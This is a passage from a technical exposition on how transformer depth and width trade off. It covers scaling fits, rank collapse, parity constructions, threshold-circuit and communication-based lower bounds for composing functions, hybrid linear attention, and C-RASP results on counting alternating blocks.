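Among small models of equal size, the deeper ones did no better than the shallower ones, and sometimes did worse. Above a certain size, the deeper ones won. For each of the six pairs of neighbouring depths, the researchers estimated the width at which the shallower model began to fall behind. If L is the depth of the shallower model, these widths follow

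$$\ln d=5.039+0.0555\,L$$

The width grows exponentially with depth, as predicted, and the fit is very close (R² = 0.998, where 1 would be perfect).

However, the threshold width grows much faster in the theorem, where it triples with every layer, than in the experiments, where it rises by 5.7% per layer and doubles about every 12.5 layers. For a width of 12,288, the transition comes near 8.6 layers according to the theorem and near 79 according to the fit to the experiments. For 48 layers, the threshold width is about 8 × 10²² according to the theorem and about 2,200 according to the fit.

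The experiments support a logarithmic relation between useful depth and width, but they don't confirm that separation rank causes it. The curve has two adjustable constants and was fitted to six points. A similar pattern could also appear if deep models are simply harder to train. Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict their finding that a model can be too deep for its size.

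Extended to larger models, the fit predicts that the best shape for GPT-3 would have been 80 layers with a width of 13,500, and that the best shape for a model with a trillion parameters would be 95 layers with a width of 30,100. Most of the smaller GPT-3 models were too shallow by this estimate. The version with 13 billion parameters, for example, had 40 layers instead of the predicted 60.

### Advice on depth and width since 2020

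Later work has shown that the best shape depends heavily on how the layers are connected and trained. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue that earlier comparisons put deep models at a disadvantage. Developers often choose the learning rate and other settings on a small model and reuse them on larger ones, but with the usual methods, settings that suit a shallow model don't suit a deep one. Their method, CompleteP, scales each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers, and adjusts the other settings to match. The best learning rate then stays about the same from 2 to 128 layers.

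With this correction, they compared seven to ten shapes at each of three sizes. The last column of this table gives the transition depth that the 2020 fit predicts for the same width.

| Weights, excluding embeddings | Best width | Best depth | Depth from the 2020 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 512 | 16 | 22 |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 24 | 34 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,984 | 32 | 46 |

The best models are shallower than the fit predicts, but their depth still grows roughly logarithmically with width, by eight layers per doubling. Three sizes and a coarse choice of shapes are not enough to rule out other patterns.

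The exact shape also matters less than the 2020 advice implied. At 1.5 billion weights, the best ratio of width to depth was 62. With CompleteP, models with a ratio as low as 11.8 had a loss within 1% of the best. With an earlier method that corrects the settings only for width, the ratio had to be at least 38.7 to come that close.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different relation between depth and width. It reanalyses about 200 training runs of the Chinchilla models and splits the loss into parts due to width (d), depth (L) and the amount of training data. The part due to width fell roughly as 1/d, and the part due to depth fell roughly as 1/L, with a fitted power of 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. If both were exactly inverse, the best depth at a fixed number of weights would grow in proportion to the width, much faster than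 logarithmically. However, according to *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), existing theory can't justify the common practice of keeping the ratio of width to depth fixed as models grow.

The residual connection also has a large effect. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each, in shapes from 16 layers with a width of 1,216 to 70 layers with a width of 640, and tuned the learning rate for each design. As models became deeper and narrower, performance got slightly worse in the standard design, which keeps a single running vector. Performance improved steadily with hyper-connections, which keep several running vectors and mix them, and with Full AttnRes, which lets each layer choose among the outputs of all earlier layers.

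| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

Both alternatives kept improving up to 70 layers. At 1.6 billion parameters, Full AttnRes still gained from depth, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear gain. *Depth Memory* (2026) reports similar tests of another alternative, which worked best with moderate shapes at 400 million parameters but improved with every increase in depth at 1.6 billion.

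Adding layers can still help a model with standard residual connections. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a model with 36 layers consistently beat a wider one with 9 layers and the same 1.01 billion weights. But deeper models can also need more computation and memory. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, going from 16 to 70 layers with about the same number of parameters raised the computation needed to read a 4,096-token input by almost half and more than doubled the memory for stored keys and values.

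### How much of the available order trained models use

The residual connection is also what keeps a deep stack of attention layers from erasing the differences between tokens. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, study softmax attention without residual connections or feed-forward networks. They prove that the vectors at all positions approach one and the same vector as the layers accumulate, which is known as rank collapse. Let r measure how far the vectors are from being identical. After L layers, this distance is at most

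$$c^{(3^L-1)/2}\;r^{\,3^L}$$

where c depends on the number of heads and the size of the weights. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.1, the limit is 10⁻³ after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three.

The exponents are the same as in the count of interaction order because attention again uses its input three times. A head gives two positions different outputs only if their queries differ, the keys differ and the values differ. When the vectors are nearly identical, each of these differences is at most proportional to r, so the result is at most proportional to r³. Repeating this multiplication creates high-order terms, but it also makes them vanish if the tokens start out nearly alike.

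A residual connection prevents the collapse by carrying the original vectors past each layer. Dong and colleagues removed these connections from three trained models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and the vectors quickly became almost identical. In theory, feed-forward networks can slow the collapse, but they made little difference in this test. The researchers caution that these networks had never trained on the inputs they received once the residual connections were removed.

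Residual connections also create many routes through the network, because information can pass through a head or bypass the layer. Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer models to memorize labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, and tested routes of different lengths separately. Routes through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing. The models could compute terms of very high order, but they relied mostly on terms from routes through few layers.

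Large language models show a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues followed tokens through Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters. For 99.6% of the tokens, the middle layers each turned the vector by a similar, small angle. In deeper models of the same family, the average turn was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. If each layer built a new level of structure on the one below, simple tokens would have stopped changing early, but very few did. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. Averaging also explains why the loss would fall as 1/L, since the squared size of the mean of L independent errors is proportional to 1/L.

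Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by swapping pairs of layers in the last three quarters of their 32-layer models and counting the swaps that changed the loss by more than 15%. About 8% of swaps did so in the standard design, compared with 35% for hyper-connections and 46% for Full AttnRes. Most late layers in the standard design are therefore partly interchangeable, which would be unlikely if each one depended on the previous layer's result.

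All these language-model measurements are averages over ordinary text. A few layers could still carry out a chain of dependent steps on the rare tokens that require one while barely affecting the average.

### High order with few layers: the odd-or-even question

A high-order task doesn't always need many layers. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of n bits has an odd or even number of ones. If each 0 is written as +1 and each 1 as −1, the product of all the numbers is −1 when the number of ones is odd and +1 when it is even. This product can't be split into a sum of terms that each involve fewer bits, so parity has the highest possible order, n.

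In the simplified network of Levine and colleagues, two layers combine at most five positions, so they can't compute parity for more than five bits. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, nevertheless construct an encoder with two layers and a width of 9 that answers correctly at every length. It places an extra token at position 0, and n includes this token. If the string contains k ones, the encoder works as follows:

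1. A head in the first layer averages over all positions, which gives k/n.
2. The feed-forward network at each position i compares k/n with a position code, i/n. It outputs 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even positions. The encoder subtracts the second result from the first. The difference is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

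For the string 10110, k is 3, so the first layer marks position 3. The second layer detects that 3 is an odd position, so the answer is "odd". The encoder counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd, without ever multiplying the five bits together.

The marking in step 2 uses the function

$$\frac{\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)}{n}$$

The formulas for interaction order assume that the network only adds, multiplies or squares. The function max(0, x) breaks this assumption because it has a sharp bend, which no polynomial of fixed degree can reproduce. When the network applies this function to an average over the whole input, terms of every order can appear.

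Parity also shows that order and separation rank measure different things. Its product is the product of the first half times the product of the second, so its rank is 1, the lowest possible for a function that isn't always zero. Each term of $a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots$ combines only two tokens, but the rank of the sum grows with every pair.

The construction's answer becomes less certain as the string grows. When n is even, the final score has size $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where the constant c sets how strongly the two heads prefer odd or even positions. With c = 1, the encoder gives "odd" a probability of about 51% for the string 10110. For a string of 999 bits with an odd number of ones, the probability is about 50.00004%. Layer normalization can enlarge the difference as much as desired, but only if it omits the small constant that practical implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

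The position code i/n is also unusual, because its value at every position depends on the length of the input. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this dependence with a three-layer construction, though every token must still be able to attend to every other. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer version that works in both encoders and decoders. This version uses ordinary softmax, a position code that doesn't depend on the length, and no layer normalization.

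The same paper proves that one layer can't compute parity at every length, however precise its numbers are, if a single feed-forward network of fixed size has to handle all lengths. The earlier argument that one layer is enough allowed the feed-forward network to compute any function, including a different one for each length.

The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes a function's answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity it is n, because every flip changes the answer. Once the final token is fixed, each head in a one-layer model returns a ratio of sums in which every term depends on one input bit. The answer therefore depends on a fixed number of weighted sums, however long the input is. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of such a function grows no faster than $\sqrt n$ times a power of log n. This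 limit is nearly exact, because one layer can decide whether more than half of the bits are ones, and the average sensitivity of that function grows as $\sqrt n$.

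## Tasks that defeat any fixed number of layers once inputs are long enough

A four-layer transformer can decide whether a string of any length contains an odd number of ones. Other simple tasks appear to be unsolvable with any fixed number of layers once the input is long enough. There are two kinds of proof for this. The first combines a proof that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in the class TC0 with an unproved assumption that the task lies outside TC0. The second needs no unproved assumption, but so far it covers only decoders and a specially designed task.

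### How threshold circuits imitate a transformer

A circuit is a network of gates that each output 0 or 1. A threshold gate tests whether the number of ones among its inputs is at least, or at most, some fixed number, such as 3. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by a family of threshold circuits whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows polynomially with input length.

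The odd-or-even question is in TC0. For four bits, the first level has four gates, which test whether the number of ones is at least 1, at most 1, at least 3 and at most 3. Exactly three of these gates output 1 if the number of ones is odd, and exactly two do if it is even. A final gate gives the answer by testing whether at least three of them output 1. Longer strings need about one gate per bit, but the depth is always two.

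Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that threshold circuits can imitate any transformer of fixed depth, as long as the number of bits stored at each position grows no faster than log n. If each position stores c log₂ n bits, the circuit for one layer works as follows:

1. The score between two positions depends on 2c log₂ n bits, which have only $n^{2c}$ possible values. A lookup table of polynomial size can list the score for each of them, and a circuit of depth 3 can implement the table. The circuit contains a copy for every pair of positions, side by side.
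2. Softmax requires a sum over n positions. Threshold circuits can add n such numbers, with the usual rounding, at a constant depth, a.
3. A second table multiplies the weights by the values (depth 3), another sum combines the results (depth a), and a third table replaces the feed-forward network (depth 3).

One layer therefore takes a depth of 9 + 2a. The whole transformer, including a table that encodes the input, takes a depth of 3 + (9 + 2a)L, which doesn't depend on n. The argument fails if each position stores many more bits, because a table for n bits would have 2ⁿ rows. Real models store few enough bits for the argument to hold, since each position has a fixed number of values with 16 or 32 bits each.

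A family of circuits can use an unrelated circuit for each input length, which lets some families solve problems that no computer program can. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also prove a stricter version of the limit, in which one program with very little memory generates all the circuits. They attribute the limit to parallelism and suggest that any architecture that is as easy to run in parallel will have a similar one.

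### Which tasks are believed to lie outside

Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and a text lists a series of swaps. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives B C A D E. The same swaps in the opposite order give C A B D E, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to determine the final order.

A circuit can track the cups by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds. This places the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. It is also one of the hardest problems in NC1. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* points out that following a chain of hops is NC1-hard if each hop rearranges five objects. A threshold circuit of constant depth could therefore track five cups at every length only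 if such circuits could solve everything in NC1. The task breaks down into a few rounds of counting, which threshold gates can do, only with four cups or fewer.

Graph connectivity is the task of deciding whether a list of two-way links contains a path between two given nodes. It is among the hardest problems in LOGSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve using memory proportional to log n, where n is the input length. This memory can hold a few positions in the input, but not a list of visited nodes.

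| Task | Among the hardest problems in | Unproved conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking permutations of five objects | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connectivity in a graph with two-way links | LOGSPACE | TC0 ≠ LOGSPACE |
| Deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string | P (polynomial time) | TC0 ≠ P |
| Deciding whether a logical formula can be true | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |

Each class in the table contains the one above it, so each conjecture implies all those below it. The claim about permutations therefore rests on the strongest assumption. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, a fixed number of layers might be enough to track the cups, but could still be too few to decide connectivity.

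Under the same conjecture, extra width is a poor substitute for depth. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth would need width that grows faster than any polynomial in n to recognize all regular languages, which include the cup task.

Complexity theorists widely believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), but a proof seems far off. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that no strong lower bounds are known even for depth-three threshold circuits.

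Popular conjectures can also turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026, when OpenAI's models disproved it (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The hypothesis concerns how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be true, and none of the conjectures in the table depends on it. But *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger version to derive a minimum running time for transformers. That version is false too, so the result now rests on a weaker assumption that the paper gave as an alternative.

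Even if the conjectures are true, they don't give a length at which a particular model starts to fail.

### A task that needs no conjecture

Chen and colleagues avoid these conjectures by counting the bits that reach each position, as in the proofs for one layer. Their task applies L functions in turn, and every function after the first also depends on a query. The starting value is $z_0$, the functions are $z_1,\dots,z_L$, and the query is $w=(w_1,\dots,w_{L-1})$. The answer is $i_L$, where

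$$i_0=z_0,\qquad i_1=z_1(i_0),\qquad i_{\ell+1}=z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\,i_\ell)\quad\text{for }\ell=1,\dots,L-1$$

The prompt lists the last function first and ends with the starting value and the query. Each entry of a function takes one token, and so does the whole query. With two functions, the prompt might describe a small hospital:

> On Monday, Ana is assigned to ward 1, Ben to ward 2, and Cleo to ward 3. On Tuesday, Dev is assigned to ward 1, Eva to ward 2, and Finn to ward 3. Gil is in ward 3, Hana is in ward 1, and Ivo is in ward 2. Who is assigned to Hana's ward on Tuesday?

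The model has to name the nurse who looks after Hana on Tuesday. Hana ($z_0$) is in ward 1 on the ward list ($z_1$), and Dev is the nurse for that ward on Tuesday ($w_1$) on the roster ($z_2$).

A decoder can do this with three layers. At the last token, the first layer fetches "Hana", the second fetches "ward 1" and the third fetches "Dev". In general, L + 1 layers with one head each are enough, and their width and precision need to grow only as a power of log n.

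Two layers can also work if the hospital is small. In one shortcut, the first layer copies all of Tuesday's nurses to the last token and Hana's ward to the token "Hana". The second layer brings the ward to the last token, where the feed-forward network picks the right nurse. In another shortcut, the first layer copies ward 1's nurses for every day to Hana's entry in the ward list, and the second layer brings them to the last token. But the first shortcut has to store a nurse for every ward and the second has to store a nurse for every day, so neither fits in a small representation once there are many wards and many days.

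Chen and colleagues prove that no cleverer shortcut avoids this kind of growth. An L-layer decoder can't always compose L functions if

$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

The feed-forward networks in the proof may compute any function, and L may be as large as roughly log log n.

### Players who forget

The proof replaces the model with people who exchange messages. In the hospital example, four people in a row hold the roster, the ward list, the patient's name and the day, in the order of the prompt. Each layer becomes one round of messages, in which each person sends everything they know to everyone before them in the row, and those people reply. The person with the day gives the answer after the last round.

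A reply may contain up to 2Hdp bits for each token the recipient holds, which is enough for the sums that attention needs from one part of the input. The person with the day holds one token, so they receive only 2Hdp bits from each of the others per round. The person with the ward list holds many tokens and receives much more. Chen and colleagues make each function far larger than the next one in the prompt, because otherwise the replies could contain the whole roster.

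A person forgets the question after replying. This rule comes from the decoder's causal mask, which prevents the vectors at the roster's positions from depending on later tokens. "Tuesday" can therefore affect what the last token retrieves from the roster, but it can't change the roster's own vectors. In an ordinary communication game, the person with the roster would remember that the question is about Tuesday and could use this in later replies to everyone.

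### Keeping the inputs indistinguishable

For two layers, the proof shows that the person with the day always learns the ward one round too late:

1. In the first round, the person with the day receives a short reply about the ward list. There are far more ward lists than possible replies, so many lists produce the same replies, whichever day it is. From these lists, choose a collection that places the patients in many different wards.
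2. In the second round, the person with the day can question the person with the roster again, but the question is the same for every list in the collection. The reply therefore can't single out the patient's ward. The person with the patient's name may already know the ward and ask about it, but the answer would reach the person with the day only in a third round.
3. There are also far more rosters than possible combinations of replies. A large set of rosters therefore produces the same replies to everyone, for every day and every list in the collection.
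4. The set is so large that two of its rosters must name different nurses for some day and ward that the question could be about. The person with the day receives the same messages in both cases and gives the same answer, so one of the answers is wrong.

Chen and colleagues extend this argument to more layers by induction. After ℓ rounds, they have a large set of possible choices for the functions $z_\ell,\dots,z_L$ that the people further along the row can't tell apart. Those people's inputs still allow many values of $i_{\ell-1}$. To add a round, Chen and colleagues select a varied collection of functions $z_\ell$ from this set. The next replies to the people further along can't depend on which member of the collection is present, so there are fewer possible replies to account for. The proof then keeps only the later functions that produce one particular set of replies.

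After L rounds, a large set of functions $z_L$ remains, and all of them lead to the same answers. If the answers were always right, these functions would have to agree on every entry that the question could reach, but the set is too large for that.

### What the threshold means for real models

The exponent $2^{-4L}$ shrinks by a factor of 16 with every layer, so the threshold is tiny at any realistic length:

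| Layers | Threshold for Hdp | Value at a million tokens | Growth when the input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{1/16}$ | 2.4 | 4.4% |
| 2 | $n^{1/256}$ | 1.06 | 0.27% |
| 3 | $n^{1/4096}$ | 1.003 | 0.017% |

The theorem does not rule out any real model. Chen and colleagues assume a precision of at least log₂ n bits, which is about 20 for a million tokens, so even a model with one head and one coordinate has Hdp = 20. The two-layer threshold exceeds log₂ n, the smallest Hdp the assumption allows, only at about 10⁸⁸⁸ tokens.

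The theorem shows that a transformer with L layers needs a representation size that grows at least as fast as some power of n, possibly a small one, while a power of log n is enough with L + 1 layers. Any positive power of n eventually outgrows any power of log n, so for long enough inputs the L-layer transformer needs a far larger representation.

The true requirement is probably much higher than the threshold. If a roster covers 1,000 wards and 1,000 days, either two-layer shortcut has to store the identities of 1,000 nurses. At 20 bits each, this takes about 20,000 bits, compared with the threshold of 1.06. But one layer of GPT-3 delivers about 198,000 bits, so a model of that width could in principle use a shortcut even with a million entries in the roster. The theorem also guarantees only that a small model gets some input wrong. Unlike the one-layer bound by Peng and colleagues, it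 doesn't give an error rate.

The two kinds of proof also cover different tasks. Composing a fixed number of functions is in TC0, and a few more layers solve it. If the conjecture is true, no fixed number of layers can solve the cup task on long enough inputs. The unconditional theorem can also give a single task with this property, if the number of functions grows with the input length n, but no faster than about log log n.

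### Why an encoder needs far fewer layers

This task is hard for a decoder because the query comes last, so earlier positions can't attend to it. In an encoder, the first layer can copy the query to every position. Once the day is known to be Tuesday, the roster lists just one nurse per ward, and every other function likewise becomes a table with one input.

The encoder can then join neighbouring tables in parallel, as with the pointer list, so each layer doubles the number of functions each table covers. Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 log₂ L + 1 layers are enough. For 32 functions, that is 11 layers, while their construction for a decoder uses 33.

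The number of layers a decoder needs therefore depends heavily on the order of the prompt. If the query came first, a decoder could also copy it to every position. The causal mask wouldn't prevent the joining either, because $z_2$ comes before $z_1$ in the prompt. The decoder would then need only about log L layers as well.

### Why a similar bound for encoders is so hard to prove

The proof relies on players who forget, so it doesn't apply to encoders. A similar bound for encoders would settle open questions about symmetric circuits. In these circuits, each gate's output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1, as with threshold gates and gates that test whether that number is odd.

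Chen and colleagues show that an encoder can imitate such a circuit. Attention heads average the inputs of a gate, which gives the number of ones, and the next layers look up the gate's output for that number. A circuit of depth D with s wires becomes an encoder with 6D layers and a representation size proportional to (s/n)². If someone proved that an 18-layer encoder needs a representation size of at least $n^\varepsilon$ for some task, where ε is a positive constant, it would follow that every symmetric circuit of depth three for that task needs about $n^{1+\varepsilon/2}$ wires. When Chen and colleagues published their proof in 2024, nobody had been able to prove that such circuits need more than $O(n)$ wires for any explicit problem. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, gives the same reason why bounds for several softmax layers are so hard to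 prove.

This obstacle depends on allowing different weights at different positions, but a real transformer uses the same weights at every position. With shared weights, a general counting argument gives a bound for encoders, but Chen and colleagues consider it uninteresting because it offers no insight specific to attention.

Known results about threshold circuits don't show that a task defeats every fixed number of layers either. The best lower bounds on the number of wires at depth D have the form $n^{1+c^{-D}}$, where c is a constant greater than 1. But imitating even one attention layer takes about n² wires, so a task could require more wires than these bounds and still be easy for an encoder.

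Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported that in November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved the first lower bound for general Boolean circuits that grows faster than n for a problem of this kind. The problem is to decide whether all items in a list are different, and the bound is n times a power of log n. General circuits are a broader class than symmetric circuits of fixed depth, but a power of log n is far smaller than the factor $n^{\varepsilon/2}$ that an encoder bound would imply.

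### Replacing full attention with linear attention

Several recent models, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, save computation by using linear attention in some of their layers. Each head in a linear attention layer keeps a running summary of d² + d numbers and updates it token by token, rather than comparing each token with all earlier ones.

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, extend the theorem to such hybrids. They consider L − 1 layers of full attention, each followed by $2^{3L^2}$ layers of linear attention, and prove that this model can't compose L functions if

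$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L-2}}$$

Three full layers are enough for two functions, but on long enough inputs, one full layer followed by 4,096 linear layers is not enough. In the message game, a linear layer lets each person pass one summary of Hd(d + 1)p bits to the next person in the row. This length doesn't depend on n, so even thousands of summaries contain far fewer bits than a long enough table. The proof covers any layer that works through a running summary, including Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet.

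At a million tokens, the threshold for two functions is only 1.01, so this theorem doesn't exclude any real model either. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the task is theoretical and that its practical implications need testing. They still conclude that linear layers don't substantially improve performance, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one task. The theorem shows that L full layers alone are not enough, but it leaves open whether linear layers could make up for the missing full layer.

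The bound is larger for plain composition of two functions, where no query intervenes. If each function has m entries, one attention layer alone needs a representation size of about m log m. When recurrent layers surround the attention layer, *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves only that the size must be at least about √m. For a million entries, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 20 million and 1,000 bits. Whether recurrent layers can reduce the required size that much is an open question.

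Models without full attention have a much stricter limit. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) studies state-space models, which pass along a running summary in every layer. A model with L such layers can compose L + 3 functions with m entries each only if d²p is at least proportional to m/L³, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

### Variants of the task

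Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, modify Chen and colleagues' hard task by adding repeated copies of its parts to the input, so that a quantum circuit of depth about log log n, followed by a single AND gate, can solve it. A decoder of fixed depth still needs a representation size that grows as a power of n, though the power is smaller than in the original theorem.

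It is less clear whether a similar bound holds for ordinary pointer lists, where each hop depends only on the previous result, with no query in between. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* describes this as an open question. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves a limit for an abstract model of attention that can fetch only a fixed number of tokens, b, in each layer. With L layers, this model can't follow 2Lb + 3 or more pointers, so with 10 layers and b = 1 it can't follow 23 or more. The limit doesn't apply to a real encoder, which can double the number of hops with each layer.

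## Tasks for which each added layer makes a difference

A decoder with one layer too few for function composition can compensate with a much larger representation. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) study a task for which no fixed width is large enough to do this. The decoder must check whether a string consists of exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. The string aaabbaa, for example, has three blocks. They prove that a decoder with k layers can do the task at every length, and that one with k − 1 layers can't, whatever its fixed width and precision. Their proof translates transformers into a small programming language called C-RASP.

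### A language of counting statements

A C-RASP program consists of statements that are true or false at each position of a string. The simplest kind is true wherever a particular symbol appears. For any statement S, #[S] is the number of positions, from the start up to the current one, where S is true. Programs can add these counts, multiply them by constants, compare them, and join statements with "and", "or" and "not". The program accepts the string if its final statement is true at the last position.

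A string of parentheses is balanced if it meets two conditions:

$$\#[\text{open}]=\#[\text{close}]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\#\big[\,\#[\text{open}]<\#[\text{close}]\,\big]=0$$

The first condition requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The second requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones along the way. This table follows the program through the string ")(()":

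| | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Closing so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | yes | no | no | no |
| Number of "yes" positions so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the end the totals are equal, but the last row is 1 instead of 0, so the program rejects the string. For "(())", the last row stays at 0 and the program accepts the string.

The nesting depth of a program is the largest number of counts nested inside one another. The first condition has depth 1. The second has depth 2, because it counts the positions where a comparison between counts is true. A program of depth 1 can use only the last symbol and the totals for the whole string. These are the same for the unbalanced string ")(()" and the balanced string "(())", so checking balance requires at least depth 2.

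Counting to a large number takes no extra depth, since the formula #[a] ≥ 1000 has depth 1. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that a logic without counts, which can only express whether something happened earlier, needs 1,000 nested statements for a run of 1,000 a's.

### One layer for each level of nesting

Yang and colleagues prove that a C-RASP program of depth L exists for a task exactly when a decoder with L layers can do it. Their decoder has a start token and no position codes. It rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, except the sums in the numerator and denominator of attention, where it rounds only the result of the division. Without this exception, evenly spread attention weights would round to zero on long enough inputs, because each weight is 1/n for an input of length n.

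The translation from programs to transformers uses attention heads that weight all earlier positions equally. Suppose the program checks whether a string has at least as many a's as b's. The head assigns +1 to each a, −1 to each b and 0 to the start token, then averages these values. The average is negative exactly when there are more b's than a's. On a long string, a negative average may be very close to zero, but the model rounds down, so the result is at least one full rounding step below zero. The feed-forward network can then give the right answer at every length.

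The opposite translation relies on fixed precision. A query with d coordinates of p bits has at most $2^{dp}$ possible values, so the program can treat each one as a separate case. In each case, it counts the positions with each possible rounded score and value. It combines these counts into the numerator and denominator, then does long division with a series of comparisons. Each layer adds one level of nesting.

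The transformer's width depends instead on the number of statements. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a width of about twice the number of statements is always enough.

### Recognizing alternating blocks

This program recognizes strings with two blocks, such as aabb:

$$\#\big[\,b\ \text{and}\ \#[a]\ge1\,\big]\ge1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\#\big[\,a\ \text{and}\ \#[b]\ge1\,\big]=0$$

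For a string to be a block of a's followed by a block of b's, some b must have an a before it, and no a may have a b before it. For three blocks (a's, then b's, then a's), the string must contain an a, a later b and a still later a, but never a b, a later a and a still later b. Checking for three symbols in order takes three nested counts. Likewise, checking for k blocks takes k levels of nesting and therefore k layers.

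An example shows why two levels are too few for three blocks. Suppose a program of depth 2 uses two innermost comparisons: whether there are more a's than b's so far, and whether there are at least ten symbols so far. Consider these two strings, in which $a^{50}$ means 50 a's in a row:

$$a^{50}\,b^{20}\;\big(b^{20}\,a^{40}\big)\;a^{10}\qquad\text{and}\qquad a^{50}\,b^{20}\;\big(a^{40}\,b^{20}\big)\;a^{10}$$

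The two strings differ only in the order of the symbols in the brackets, which form three blocks in the first string and five in the second. Throughout the bracketed part, the running count of a's stays between 50 and 90 and the running count of b's stays between 20 and 40, so both comparisons stay true in both strings. The outer count therefore includes the same number of a's and the same number of b's in both strings. It gives the same result for both, so the program is wrong about one of them.

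For the general proof, Yang and colleagues draw each string as a path on a grid. Each a moves the path one step to the right, and each b moves it one step up. An innermost comparison then divides the grid along a straight line. The proof has three steps:

1. A program contains a fixed number of these lines, so a large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of them crosses. Fix the beginning of the string so that the path enters the rectangle at its lower left corner, and fix the end so that it leaves at the upper right corner.
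2. The innermost comparisons never change inside the rectangle. Outside it, the string is fixed. Each comparison can therefore give way to a statement that depends only on the position and on the total numbers of a's and b's. This removes one level of nesting.
3. Repeat this inside the rectangle until only one level remains. What is left of the program can't detect the order of the symbols in the free middle part.

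Each repetition adds only one block to the fixed beginning, because the rectangle can always touch the top or right edge of the grid. A program of depth L therefore has L fixed blocks at the start. The free part can bring the total to L + 1 or L + 3 blocks without changing the program's answer.

The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of the input length at which a real model fails. The grid may have to triple in width for each innermost comparison, and a wide transformer corresponds to a program with an enormous number of these comparisons.

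Yang and colleagues also study programs that can count both to the left and to the right. Each added level then lets a program handle two more blocks instead of one, because it can start in the middle and check both sides. They prove this for the programming language, not for encoders.

### The experiment

To test the prediction, Yang and colleagues trained decoders with 1 to 10 layers and no positional encodings on strings with 3 to 12 blocks. At every position in a valid string, the models predicted which symbols could come next. For this task, this is equivalent to determining whether the string so far already has all k blocks.

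Predicting symbols takes two fewer layers than classifying strings. Every string is valid, so the model doesn't need to check the first block, and it can identify the last block from the current symbol. With three blocks, for example, the model only has to check whether the current symbol is an a and whether a b has already appeared, which takes one count. The theory therefore predicts that L layers can handle L + 2 blocks but not L + 3.

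Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, attribute the gain to a general difference between using a model to classify strings and using it to predict one symbol at a time. A classifier would need to look at the previous position to check every pair of neighbouring symbols, and C-RASP has no direct way to do this. A predictor performs the check automatically, because each prediction limits the next symbol.

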